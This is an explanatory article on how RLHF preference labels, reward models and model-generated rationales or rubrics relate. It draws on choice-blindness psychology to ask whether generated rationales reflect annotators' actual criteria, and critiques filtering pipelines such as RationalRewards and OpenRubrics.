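# When Generated Rationales Use Different Criteria from the Humans Who Labelled the Data

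## Preference labels, rationales and rubrics: how they fit together

Developers train AI chatbots partly on people's judgments about which of two answers is better, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. More recently, developers have also used written explanations of why the better response is better (rationales) or lists of the qualities that make a response good (rubrics). Language models often write this text because people are slow and expensive, but the qualities it describes may not be the ones people based their choices on.

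### How a choice becomes a label

A preference label records which of two responses a person, or a model standing in for one, judged better. Developers ask for comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF. The label is only relative, so if both responses are wrong, the preferred one is just the less wrong of the two.

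*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA collected about 40,000 labelled pairs. An annotator sees a prompt and two responses, each from a different language model, and picks a score from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to +3 (Response 2 is much better). The scale has no option for a tie, but the annotator can reject both responses as invalid. The annotator then justifies the choice in one or two sentences. Three to five people do this independently for each pair. The team keeps the three scores that are closest together, discards the pair if even those differ by more than two points, and rounds the average. It excludes pairs with a final score of zero from reward-model training.

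This filtering makes the labels look much more unanimous than the annotators were. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which describes an earlier dataset built in nearly the same way, reports annotator agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.489 for the raw scores and 0.878 after the team dropped outlying scores, disputed pairs and ties.

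Annotators also work from instructions. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, they should rank responses by overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Length should normally not directly affect the ranking, but if two responses are otherwise tied, annotators should slightly prefer the shorter one. Each of these is a criterion, meaning a single quality by which someone compares responses.

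### From labels to a reward model

The standard recipe for fitting a reward model comes from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. The reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the reward r. The Bradley-Terry model turns two rewards into a probability:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give the winner a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives it 0.73, and a lead of two points gives it 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the actual winners more probable. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which is 0.13 if the model gave the winner a probability of 0.88 and 2.13 if it gave the winner 0.12. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls this logistic regression on reward differences. Because the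 formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, adding ten points to both doesn't change the prediction, and a reward is meaningful only in comparison with another.

A preference label can record how much better one response is, as well as which one is better. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues multiplied each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". Accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of pairs with a known better response, rose from 91.5% to 92.7%. The weighted loss still includes no information about why the preferred response was better.

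### What the labels leave open

Take a reward with just two criteria:

r = w1 · accuracy + w2 · brevity

Training has to find the weights w1 on accuracy and w2 on brevity. Suppose that in every training pair the winner is one unit more accurate and one unit briefer than the loser. The winner then scores w1 + w2 higher in every pair, so the loss depends only on that sum. If training stops when the sum is 2, the weights could be (2, 0), which reward only accuracy, or (0, 2), which reward only brevity. Both give the winner a probability of σ(2) ≈ 0.88 of being preferred, so more pairs of the same kind can't distinguish between these weightings.

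Now comes a new pair. One response is accurate but long and the other is inaccurate but short, with a gap of one unit on each criterion. The accurate response's lead is w1 − w2, and the rules part ways:

| Weights (accuracy, brevity) | Probability for the winner of a training pair | Probability for the accurate but long response |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |

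Something other than the labels has to determine which row the reward model learns. A common training penalty on large weights would favour (1, 1), which has the smallest sum of squares, regardless of which criteria the annotators used. A written explanation such as "because it is shorter" favours (0, 2). If the annotators had judged by accuracy, that explanation would push the reward model towards the wrong rule while remaining consistent with every label.

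Real pairs are less tidy than this. Some winners are accurate and long, and those pairs help to separate the weights, so the choice of pairs determines what distinctions a reward model can learn. But the difficulty remains. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a paper from Alibaba, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write the ideal reward in the same form, as weights times quality dimensions, and let the weights change with the prompt. For a factual question, accuracy far outweighs politeness. They argue that label-only training does not capture which dimension decided a particular pair, so the reward model relies on patterns across the whole dataset. If most winners are detailed, the weight on detail may rise for every prompt.

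Length is an easy pattern of this kind to measure. In *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) found that preferred responses in the UltraFeedback dataset average 1,305 characters, while rejected ones average 1,124. In the Orca dataset, preferred responses are shorter, averaging 784 characters against 978. A model could learn to favour longer responses from UltraFeedback and shorter ones from Orca, whether or not length decided any of the choices.

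### What rationales and rubrics add

A rationale is a written explanation of why one response is better than the other. The HelpSteer annotators' short justifications are rationales. As far as its makers knew, HelpSteer2-Preference was the first open general-purpose preference dataset to include human-written rationales. A rationale generator is a language model that writes rationales for preference data. Just and colleagues gave small off-the-shelf models existing pairs, told them which response had won, and asked them to explain why. The researchers then trained another model both to favour the winning responses and to reproduce the explanations. When the rationales mentioned conciseness, the trained model's responses became much shorter.

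A generative reward model reads two responses, writes its own rationale, and ends with a single token, A or B, as its verdict. *CAMEL* (2026) contrasts it with the older scalar reward model, which outputs only a number. Training can reward the generative model for the final token alone, in which case nothing checks the rationale.

A rubric is an explicit list of criteria for judging responses. Manning, the publisher of Lambert's book, describes rubrics as a way to turn task-specific criteria into training signals that a machine can almost verify. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), a judge model gives a response 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, repeats this three times and keeps the median. The reward is the sum of these scores, each multiplied by the criterion's weight. With a weight of 3 on accuracy and 1 on brevity, an accurate but long response would earn 3 points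 and a short but wrong one would earn 1. These weights correspond to w1 and w2 in the earlier example, except that they are explicit and set by whoever writes the rubric.

The most obvious reason to have models write all this is that it is cheaper. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human-labelled pair costs about $1.30, while a pair that one model generates and another labels costs one to two cents. The human figure covers only labour and comes from dividing an earlier project's crowdworker bill of at least $60,000 by its 39,000 to 45,000 samples, then taking the low end. Specialists with degrees presumably charge more, and writing a reason takes longer than clicking on a preferred response. Lambert estimates that even a smaller contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000.

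Human-written rationales are scarce. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba note that most existing datasets contain only labels, and *EnGRICH* (2026), which follows their design, trains on 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 without. AI companies still value human labels, though. Lambert writes in *Synthetic Data & Distillation* that the leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. One natural compromise is to have people supply the labels and a model supply the rationales, but the model's rationales can then use different criteria from the people who labelled the data.

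Developers also want more information from each label. A choice between two responses carries at most one bit, while a sentence of explanation can carry much more. Just and colleagues found that a model trained with rationales needed about 3,000 Orca pairs to beat the starting model 60% of the time, while one trained on labels alone needed about 9,000. However, extra text does not always help. When Wang and colleagues trained a judge on the human justifications in HelpSteer2, it scored 88.1% on RewardBench, while the same model trained only on the verdicts scored 90.0%. They tested one fine-tuning method on fewer than 7,000 pairs, so this is limited evidence against assuming that adding reasons to labels improves training.

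*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) credits written rationales with making judgments easier to interpret, and calls scalar rewards opaque and prone to surface bias. A developer can check a sentence such as "Response B gives the wrong date" but can't check a reward of 4.7 in the same way. However, training a model to write rationales takes more computing time. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues list 30 node-hours (hours on a server of AI chips) to train a scalar reward model on the full dataset and 3,264 to train a generative one. A rationale also helps the developer understand the verdict only if the stated reason contributed to it.

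### Three reasons behind one label

A single preference label can have three different "reasons" attached to it, each based on a different criterion. An annotator might prefer Response 1 because it sounds confident, which is the cause of the choice, but write in the justification box that it is more accurate, which is the stated reason. A language model that is then shown the same pair and told that Response 1 won might write that it has the clearer structure, which is the generator's reason.

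The case is plausible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that labelers may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, and that time pressure, written instructions and cultural habits affect their judgments. The order of the responses may matter too. In HelpSteer2, the second response won 41.6% of the comparisons and the first won 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that the response people read last may have made a stronger impression. If the second explanation is right, some of those labels depend on reading order, which no annotator would give as a reason.

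Stated reasons are easier to study because they exist as text. Wang and colleagues searched the HelpSteer3 justifications for keywords and found that 49.4% had words about correctness and 31.2% had words about length or detail. The second figure looks high for a criterion that the guidelines reserve for ties, although the keywords include "detailed" and "thorough", which an annotator might use to praise completeness. These counts measure only what annotators wrote. The guidelines forbid phrases like "I think that" and require each justification to open with a set formula naming the better response, so annotators write claims about the two texts and don't describe their own thinking. Experiments on choice blindness, in which people explain choices they never made, suggest that even an honest account could be mistaken.

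The generator receives the two responses and perhaps the label, but has no access to the annotator. Its rationale is therefore a hypothesis about why someone might have preferred one response to the other. The hypothesis may be correct, and may even describe the better response more accurately than the annotator did, but the label alone cannot confirm it.

### Two ways to depart from the humans

A generator can reach a different verdict from the annotators, or the same verdict for different reasons. *Judging the Justification* (2026) scores a judgment's verdict and rationale separately, then combines them. The verdict score O is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not, Q is the quality score of the rationale, and the total is (O + λQ) / (1 + λ), with λ between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5 and Q runs from 0 to 1, a correct verdict with a worthless rationale scores 0.67 and a wrong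 verdict with a perfect rationale scores 0.33. A correct verdict always outscores a wrong one, and the rationale decides the ranking between judgments whose verdicts agree.

Comparing a model's verdict with the human label shows whether they agree, but not whether they agree for the same reasons. There are only two possible verdicts, so a random guess is right about half the time. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba contrast this with mathematics problems, where faulty reasoning rarely leads to the correct answer. In one of their examples, a generative reward model and a human critic both prefer the first of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The model calls both answers factually correct and picks the first for its structure, whereas the human picked it because the second contained historical errors.

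Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a similar case in *R-Align*. Someone writes that a presentation went terribly, and a judge model picks the kinder of two replies because it uses a bulleted list. The reference rationale, which the team treats as correct, justifies the same choice by the reply's empathy. In their tests, from under 2% to over 60% of correct verdicts came with such a mismatch, depending on the model and the benchmark. But another model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference rationales. For one of the three benchmarks, it combined human annotators' comments. The other two had only labels, so Gemini saw which response had won and supplied a reason. A mismatch on those two therefore shows that two models disagree, not that the judge departed from the annotators' reasons.

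## Do human labels have reasons that a rationale could match?

People can be wrong about why they chose something, so a human-written justification isn't necessarily a better reference than one from a language model, even though the person who wrote it also made the choice. Psychologists have studied such mistakes since the 1970s, and a recent experiment looked for them in preference labelling.

### Swapping the annotators' choices

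In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid study participants. Each person read 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and picked the better response in each pair. After ten of the 20 choices, Wu showed the participant one response on a new page, told them they had picked it, and asked them to justify the choice. On four of those ten pages, it was actually the response they had rejected.

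Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91.0% went undetected (95% interval 86.2% to 94.2%). Each of the 50 participants had four swaps, and 39 missed all four. The interval treats the 200 trials as independent despite this grouping, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

In one trial, the question was why people call Lucifer the morning star. The participant chose a response about the planet Venus appearing as a bright star in the morning sky. The next page showed the other response, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky aside from the moon and sun. The participant praised this response as specific and accurate, and cited its claim about brightness. That claim wasn't in the response they had chosen, so it can't have been the reason for their choice.

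Wu sorted the justifications by which response they described:

| What the participant wrote about | Justifications (of 200) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The response they had originally chosen | 69 | Praise for details about Columbus that only the chosen response contained |
| The swapped-in response | 42 | Praise for a list of steps that only the rejected response contained |
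| Nothing specific to either | 71 | "Good response. I like it" |

The 42 justifications that describe the swapped-in response are clear cases of post-hoc rationalization, meaning that people gave reasons that did not produce their choice. The 69 that describe the original choice refer to text that was no longer on the screen, so these participants must have remembered something about the response they chose. This suggests that people still remember some of their real reasons when they write the justification, but it doesn't prove it, because someone can remember a detail that had no effect on their choice. Some participants may also have noticed the swap without objecting. Nine people who raised no objection during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

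The experiment has other limits. It used one dataset and short responses of 50 to 500 characters. The participants agreed with the dataset's own labels only 56.1% of the time, so many pairs may have been close calls. Language models sorted the justifications. Wu reports a manual check, but a second round of model raters reclassified 13 of the justifications. The justification page displayed only one response. Professional annotation platforms often keep both on screen, which would probably make a swap easier to notice.

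The swap experiment shows that people can write a normal-looking justification for a choice they didn't make. Justifications for undetected swaps were no different in length or timing from justifications for choices participants had made. The experiment is weak evidence about whether the original labels were sound, because participants chose before the swap and nobody had to make the same choice twice. On its own, it doesn't support Wu's broader conclusion that the way developers ask for preferences partly creates those preferences.

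### What people know about their own choices

Wu adapted the method from *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), in which 120 people each looked at 15 pairs of photographed faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the wrong photograph, then asked the participant why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at once and no more than 26% in total, including those identified in an interview afterwards. The researchers named this effect choice blindness. Participants' explanations for the swapped faces were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for the faces they had actually chosen. Some explanations mentioned features that only the new face had, while others fitted only the original. One participant held a photograph of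 a solemn woman and said they had chosen her because she smiled.

One objection is that participants noticed the swap and were afraid to say so. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that the interviews had ruled this out, but the team acknowledged that asking participants directly during the task would probably have revealed more detections.

*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents choice blindness as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked.

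Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people report a plausible cause for a choice instead of looking up the actual cause in memory. The knit of a stocking is a plausible reason to like it, but its place on a table is not. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, annotators would rarely mention reading order even when it affected their choice.

Nisbett and another colleague, Bellows, tested this idea with a job application. Participants read about a woman who wanted to be a crisis counsellor, and the researchers varied five facts, such as whether she had excellent grades and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her and then reported how much each fact had influenced each rating. Other people, who never saw the application, predicted how such facts would influence them.

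When participants rated her intelligence, their reports of what had influenced them were very accurate, with a correlation of 0.94 with the facts' real effects. The outsiders' predictions were just as accurate, at 0.98. When participants rated how much they liked her, the correlation was −0.31, meaning their reports tended to run opposite to the real effects. On all four ratings in the study, participants' reports closely matched the outsiders' predictions, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. Nisbett and Wilson therefore argue that a report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the prediction of an outsider who knows only the general situation.

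Like an outside observer, a rationale generator reads the responses and produces a plausible reason for preferring one of them. It has learned what counts as plausible from human writing. If an annotator and a generator both write "because it is more accurate", their agreement doesn't show whether they both identified the real cause of the annotator's choice or both relied on the same common assumption about good answers.

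Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report their reasons accurately when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and few other plausible causes are present. They also discuss clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, whose stated reasons at least partly matched the factors that predicted their judgments. These professionals had learned explicit rules about what to weigh, and Nisbett and Wilson credit them with remembering those rules, not with insight into their own minds.

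### Giving reasons can change the choice

Asking for reasons may also affect the labels people give. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students rated strawberry jams. The ratings of students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam had a correlation of 0.11 with those of expert tasters, compared with 0.55 for students who did not.

Disagreeing with experts about jam isn't obviously a mistake, so a later experiment tested whether people were happy with their own choices. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) asked 43 students to rate five posters and then let them take one home. About half first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. Of these students, 64% took a Monet or a Van Gogh, compared with 95% of the others. The remaining students in both groups took a humorous poster,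 such as a cat with a caption. When the researchers phoned about three and a half weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters.

Wilson and colleagues suggest that people who analyse their reasons focus on the qualities that are easiest to put into words, and temporarily adopt the preference those qualities imply. For an annotator, a numbered list may be easier to praise than a sympathetic tone. HelpSteer3's annotators score each pair of responses before they justify the score, which offers some protection. But after the first few pairs they know they will have to justify their scores, and they could start choosing the response that is easier to defend. The effect may be weaker for experts. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people who knew a lot about politics did not change their political attitudes after analysing their reasons.

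### What critics dispute

Psychologists still disagree about how much these experiments show. Nisbett and Wilson themselves noted that shoppers might have denied the influence of position to avoid looking silly. Critics later objected to the statistics in several of the 1977 studies, and a reanalysis of the job-application experiment found evidence that participants did have access to their reasons.

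The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks challenge the jam study in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. They argue that the students apparently knew the immediate basis for their ratings, even if it differed from the experts', because their written reasons closely matched those ratings. They concede that the students may have been trying to look consistent. They also note that most students tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, which could have blurred their memories. In an early version, five students wrote their reasons after each jam and agreed more with the experts, but five people are too few to be conclusive.

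*Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, Dewey's review of Newell and Shanks's book, summarises their wider claim that much of the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions fails to replicate. Sher and Winkielman (2014) replied to an earlier version of the argument. They accept that such evidence is only as good as the test of what people are aware of, but think that Newell and Shanks understate how much evidence there is.

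A philosophical objection may matter more for preference labels. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stockings study confuse the process of deciding with the psychological causes of that process. A shopper could know that she was comparing the knit without knowing that the last pair's knit looked finer because of its position. Similarly, an annotator could correctly report that they were judging accuracy even though reading order made one response seem more accurate. A developer could then use the report to learn which criterion the annotator applied, but would still need to account for reading order to predict the labels.

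### When annotators read a model's reasons first

So far, the annotators have given their own reasons. Showing them a generated rationale before they choose a label could save some of that work, but the rationale may change which label they choose.

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested a similar situation using 100 commonsense questions, half of them about social scenarios, with the right answer and one wrong answer to each. For each answer, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one argument that it was plausible and another that it was implausible. People then rated the answers from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading one or both arguments. The researchers compared the averages of these 3,000 ratings with earlier ratings by people who had read no arguments.

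| Answers | Change after argument for | Change after argument against | Change after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, social questions | −0.26 | −1.39 | −0.75 |
| Wrong, social questions | +0.47 | −0.49 | +0.05 |
| Right, general questions | −0.44 | −1.08 | −0.65 |
| Wrong, general questions | +0.45 | −0.45 | −0.17 |

Arguments against right answers had the largest effect, lowering their average rating by more than a point. Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers but lowered those of right ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people question whether it is obvious. Right answers still lost about 0.7 points when people read both sides.

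These people rated single answers rather than choosing between two responses, so the effect may be larger or smaller in preference labelling, but the risk is similar. An annotator who would have chosen Response B for its accuracy might first read a generated rationale that praises Response A's structure, then choose A and write that it has the better structure. The generated rationale would then match the stated reason, and perhaps the real cause, because it had influenced the annotator. A developer who measured only the agreement would conclude that the generated rationales reflected human preferences well.

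The simplest precaution is to collect the label and the human reason before showing the annotator any generated text. If researchers show rationales first, they need a comparison group that labels the same pairs without them. Otherwise they can't tell how many labels the rationales changed.

### The case for asking annotators for reasons

Despite these problems, asking for reasons might improve labels. Annotators who have to name a fault have to look for one, and careless clicking becomes easier to spot. The evidence for this is indirect. In the face experiment, participants with unlimited time noticed more swaps than those given two or five seconds, although even the best group noticed no more than 27%. The MIT Press Reader article defends deliberately weighing reasons for difficult decisions, arguing that nothing else can replace the thinking. Wu recommends having annotators state their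 criteria before they choose, but acknowledges that writing a justification could make people either more or less likely to notice a swap.

The evidence that reasons distort choices also comes mostly from matters of taste. A person can't be wrong about liking a Monet in the way they can be wrong about a date. If a labeller reads carefully and finds a factual error they missed at first, the changed label is probably better.

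HelpSteer3's procedure suits this kind of judgment. Its annotators follow an explicit ranking of criteria, much as the clinicians and stockbrokers had formal rules. They justify each choice just after making it, so they have little time to forget their reasons. Several annotators judge each pair independently, so a developer can also check whether more than one found the same fault. However, the guidelines could create some false agreement, because an annotator who liked a response's tone knows that correctness ranks higher and may write about correctness instead.

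Readers can also check a concrete reason against the text. If an annotator writes that Response 2 gives the wrong date, anyone can look up the date. In Wu's experiment, this check would have caught the 42 justifications that described the swapped-in response, because the response the participant had chosen lacked the quality they praised, but it could not have helped with the 71 generic ones. Passing the check also shows only that the claim is true. If Response 2 has a wrong date and a rude tone, the annotator may have rejected it for the tone and noticed the date while looking for something to write.

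### When a human reason is a usable reference

A rationale can match an annotator's reasons for a label only if the annotator had a preference to begin with. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no real opinion. Some gave nearly random answers when an interviewer repeated the question months later. An annotator with no preference between two responses still has to click on one, which leaves no reasons for a rationale to match.

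One remedy is to give annotators some of the same pairs again, in a different session and with the order reversed. If the choice changes, a developer shouldn't treat the accompanying reason as a reference. Developers also can't assume that inconsistent answers will average out. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

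An annotator can consistently apply a different criterion from the one the developer meant, so consistency isn't sufficient. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. All three could write that a response is more helpful, so a usable reason has to say what the response did that helped.

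Even when a choice is stable and the stated reason is specific and true, something else may have caused the choice. One label isn't enough to find out, but a developer could correct only the wrong date in Response 2 and ask new annotators to compare the pair. If they still reject it as often as before, the date probably didn't decide the original choices. Like varying one fact in a job application, this tests the cause across a group without relying on people's explanations of their own choices. Testing every pair would be too expensive, but a sample would show which kinds of stated reasons usually match the actual causes.

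How much of this a project needs depends on what it uses the reasons for. If several HelpSteer3 annotators independently report a wrong date and the date is wrong, a model's rationale that doesn't mention it misses a real fault, even if the annotators first disliked the response for some other reason. If a single annotator writes that a response is "more engaging" and the model writes that it is warmer, the disagreement is much weaker evidence against the model, because the annotator may be guessing too.

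## Rationales written after the generator has seen the label

Developers often have preference labels but no reasons for them. A common solution is to show a language model the prompt, the two responses and the label, and ask it why the labelled winner was preferred. The result is a label-conditioned rationale. The developer then discards rationales that don't favour the labelled winner and trains a reward model on the rest.

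Generators often disagree with annotators about which response is better, and without the label, they will then write reasons for a choice the annotator didn't make. When given the label, a generator usually argues for the annotator's choice, though its reasons may not be the annotator's.

*STaR* (2022), by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, is a forerunner of this method. They had a language model reason through problems and kept the reasoning that reached the correct answer. When the model failed, they gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked it to reason again, and trained it on the successful attempts as though there had been no hint. A preference label has only two possible values, so reaching the right one is much weaker evidence of good reasoning than reaching the right answer in arithmetic.

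### How RationalRewards makes its rationales

*RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to AI-generated images. The team started with about 80,000 labelled pairs of images without explanations. A teacher model, Qwen3-VL-32B, receives the user's request, both images and the label, which is given in a line beginning "Hint: human preference is". It compares the images on four aspects: how well they follow the request, how well an edit preserves the rest of the original, physical and visual quality, and any text in the image. For each aspect, the teacher writes a justification, scores both images from 1 to 4 and names a winner.

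The developers, not the annotators, chose these four aspects. If an annotator preferred an image because the dog in it looked friendlier, the teacher still has to explain the choice under one of the four aspects.

A consistency filter then keeps a rationale only if a model using it recovers the original label. The teacher receives its own rationale without the hint and predicts that A is preferred, that B is preferred, or that they tie. About 72% of rationales pass, which leaves roughly 57,600 pairs. Wang and colleagues found that the rejected 28% included rationales that described things not in the images, favoured the losing image despite the hint, or were too vague to favour either image.

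This test is easy to pass because its prompt, as printed in the paper's appendix, contains the request and the rationale but not the images. The teacher only has to read a text that already names a winner on each aspect and say which image won overall. If Image A won, a rationale that praises it for a sunset it doesn't contain can still pass.

A 28% failure rate is high for such an easy test. The teacher may often have disagreed with the label and argued for the option it preferred. Without hints, it agrees with the labels on only 64% to 76% of pairs in the paper's five test sets. If disagreement explains many of the rejections, the filter mostly removes human choices that the teacher couldn't explain. The remaining pairs would then make people's preferences look closer to the teacher's than they are.

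Finally, the team trains a smaller student model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to write the surviving rationales without seeing the label. The student also has to score single images, so the teacher writes an assessment of each image alone, with the rationale for the pair as a hint. In the prompt, the team tells the teacher not to mention this hint and adds, "Act as if you assess by your own judgement." The student then learns from text that looks like an independent assessment but was guided by the rationale for the pair.

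### The rationale as a hidden variable

Wang and colleagues justify these steps with a probability argument. Let x be the request and the two images, y the label and z the rationale. They treat z as a hidden variable, meaning something that would help explain the data but that nobody recorded. The argument uses two distributions:

- q(z|x,y) is the probability that the teacher, which sees the label, writes rationale z.
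- P(z,y|x) is the probability that the student, which doesn't, writes rationale z and then gives verdict y. It equals P(z|x) · P(y|x,z).

The aim is to make the student's probability of the human label, P(y|x), as high as possible. Calculating it exactly would mean adding up P(z,y|x) over every rationale the student could write. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(z|x,y) turns the sum into an average over the teacher's rationales. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, which gives a lower bound:

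log P(y|x) ≥ E_q[log P(y|x,z)] − KL(q(z|x,y) ‖ P(z|x))

The first term is the average log-probability of the human label given the teacher's rationale, which filtering is meant to raise. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the teacher's rationales are from what the student would write without the label. Training the student on those rationales reduces this divergence. The two terms describe the actual procedure only approximately, because the filter uses the teacher's verdicts and not the student's.

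A small example with text responses shows what the bound leaves open. Suppose Response A won, and the untrained student would write one of three rationales:

| Rationale | Chance the student writes it | Chance it then picks A |
|---|---|---|
| "A is more accurate" | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| "A is briefer" | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| "B is better written" | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The student picks A half the time, so log P(y|x) is −0.69. If the teacher always cites accuracy, the first term of the bound is log 0.95 = −0.05, the KL divergence is log(1/0.25) = 1.39, and the bound is −1.44. The numbers are the same if the teacher always cites brevity. In both cases, once the student has learned to copy the teacher every time, the divergence falls to zero and the bound rises to −0.05. The bound therefore doesn't favour the criterion the annotator used, just as the labels didn't favour either the accuracy or the brevity weights,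 which fit them equally well.

The paper's appendix shows that the gap between the bound and log P(y|x) is the divergence between the teacher's rationales and the "true posterior". This term refers to the rationales the student would associate with the label, not to the annotator's reasons.

### Rationales with and without the hint

To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained a second student on the same amount of text from the same teacher, but without the label-conditioned procedure. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each model agreed with the labels.

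| Test set | Untrained student | Trained without hints | RationalRewards | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMRB2, new images | 59.4 | 57.4 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| MMRB2, edits | 61.7 | 65.6 | 70.3 | 67.3 |
| EditReward-Bench | 51.9 | 56.8 | 66.2 | 64.2 |
| GenAI-Bench, new images | 55.1 | 59.3 | 69.8 | 66.9 |
| GenAI-Bench, edits | 50.1 | 62.8 | 80.1 | 76.3 |

On all five sets, the RationalRewards student scores higher than the student trained without hints, by 4.7 to 17.3 points. It also outscores its own teacher on all five, though by only 0.1 points on the first. Copying the teacher is unlikely to explain the student's lead over it, so the human labels probably contributed something.

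It isn't clear that the rationales caused the difference between the students. The comparison removes the filter along with the hint, so the second student apparently learned nothing from the human labels. A fairer comparison would train a student on rationales the teacher wrote without seeing the label, keeping only those that reached the human verdict. Another would train a student on the labels alone. The figures all measure verdicts, so they don't show whether either student's reasons resembled the annotators'.

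### Making rubrics from a winner and a loser

Rubrics can be generated in the same way. In *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads a prompt with a chosen and a rejected response. It lists the prompt's explicit requirements, such as a length limit, as "hard rules", then notes specific reasons why the chosen response is better and converts each into a general "principle". An observation that the chosen response correctly called Zeus a myth has to become a principle that could apply to any topic, so the rubric loses the part of the reason that is easiest to check.

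A judge model then compares the responses again using the rubric, and the team keeps the rubric only if the judge picks the labelled winner. The rule is looser for ranked lists. Four ranked responses make six pairs, and the team keeps a rubric if the judge gets at least three right, although it discards the pairs the judge got wrong. A judge that flipped a coin for every pair would get at least three right about 66% of the time.

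Some of these labels don't come from people either. Two reward models ranked the responses in the science and medical data, and automatic checks determined which response won in one instruction-following dataset. On those pairs, a rubric that recovers the label is matching the output of other software.

*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a step before writing the rubric. A model first profiles each response on whichever dimensions suit the prompt, and must support each judgment with passages from the prompt and the response. A teacher model then reads the two profiles and writes a short rubric explaining why the preferred response won. The team again keeps only rubrics that lead a judge to the original label. With these rubrics, an untuned judge averaged 85.8% on three benchmarks, compared with 79.0% when the teacher wrote rubrics without the profiles.

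The required passages make it harder to invent a fault. But CDRRM says that its profiles isolate the "causal factors" behind preferences. Neither the profiles nor the filter can establish this, because a passage can prove that a response contains an error but not that the annotator noticed it.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses labelled pairs of images. For each pair, a model writes five candidate rubrics that explain why the winner won. A verifier checks whether each rubric picks out the winner. If it doesn't, another model call rewrites the rubric using the verifier's criticism, up to five times. About 87% of rubrics pass at the first attempt and fewer than 4% are discarded, so roughly 9% pass after rewriting. A model then merges the rubrics that passed into one rubric for the whole task.

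The rewriting makes a pass less informative, because a rubric that fails several times and then passes may have improved, or the model may have reworded it until the verifier accepted it. The paper calls the check a "weak safeguard" against self-reinforcing errors.

### What a rubric or rationale proves by passing

Wang and colleagues call a rationale explanatory if it contains enough information to predict the preference. A filtered rationale can meet that standard without describing anything that influenced the annotator, so it is not necessarily the correct explanation of the label.

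Suppose Response A is more accurate and shorter than Response B. One generator writes that A wins because it is accurate, and another writes that A wins because it is short and that accuracy hardly matters. The two rationales disagree about what counts, but a judge given either one will pick A, so both pass the filter. Rationales for opposite verdicts can also pass if the label changes. When Palta and colleagues asked GPT-4o to argue that an answer was plausible and then that it was implausible, it did both. A generator given the wrong label could similarly argue for the losing response, and a filter that reads only the rationale would recover the wrong label just as easily.

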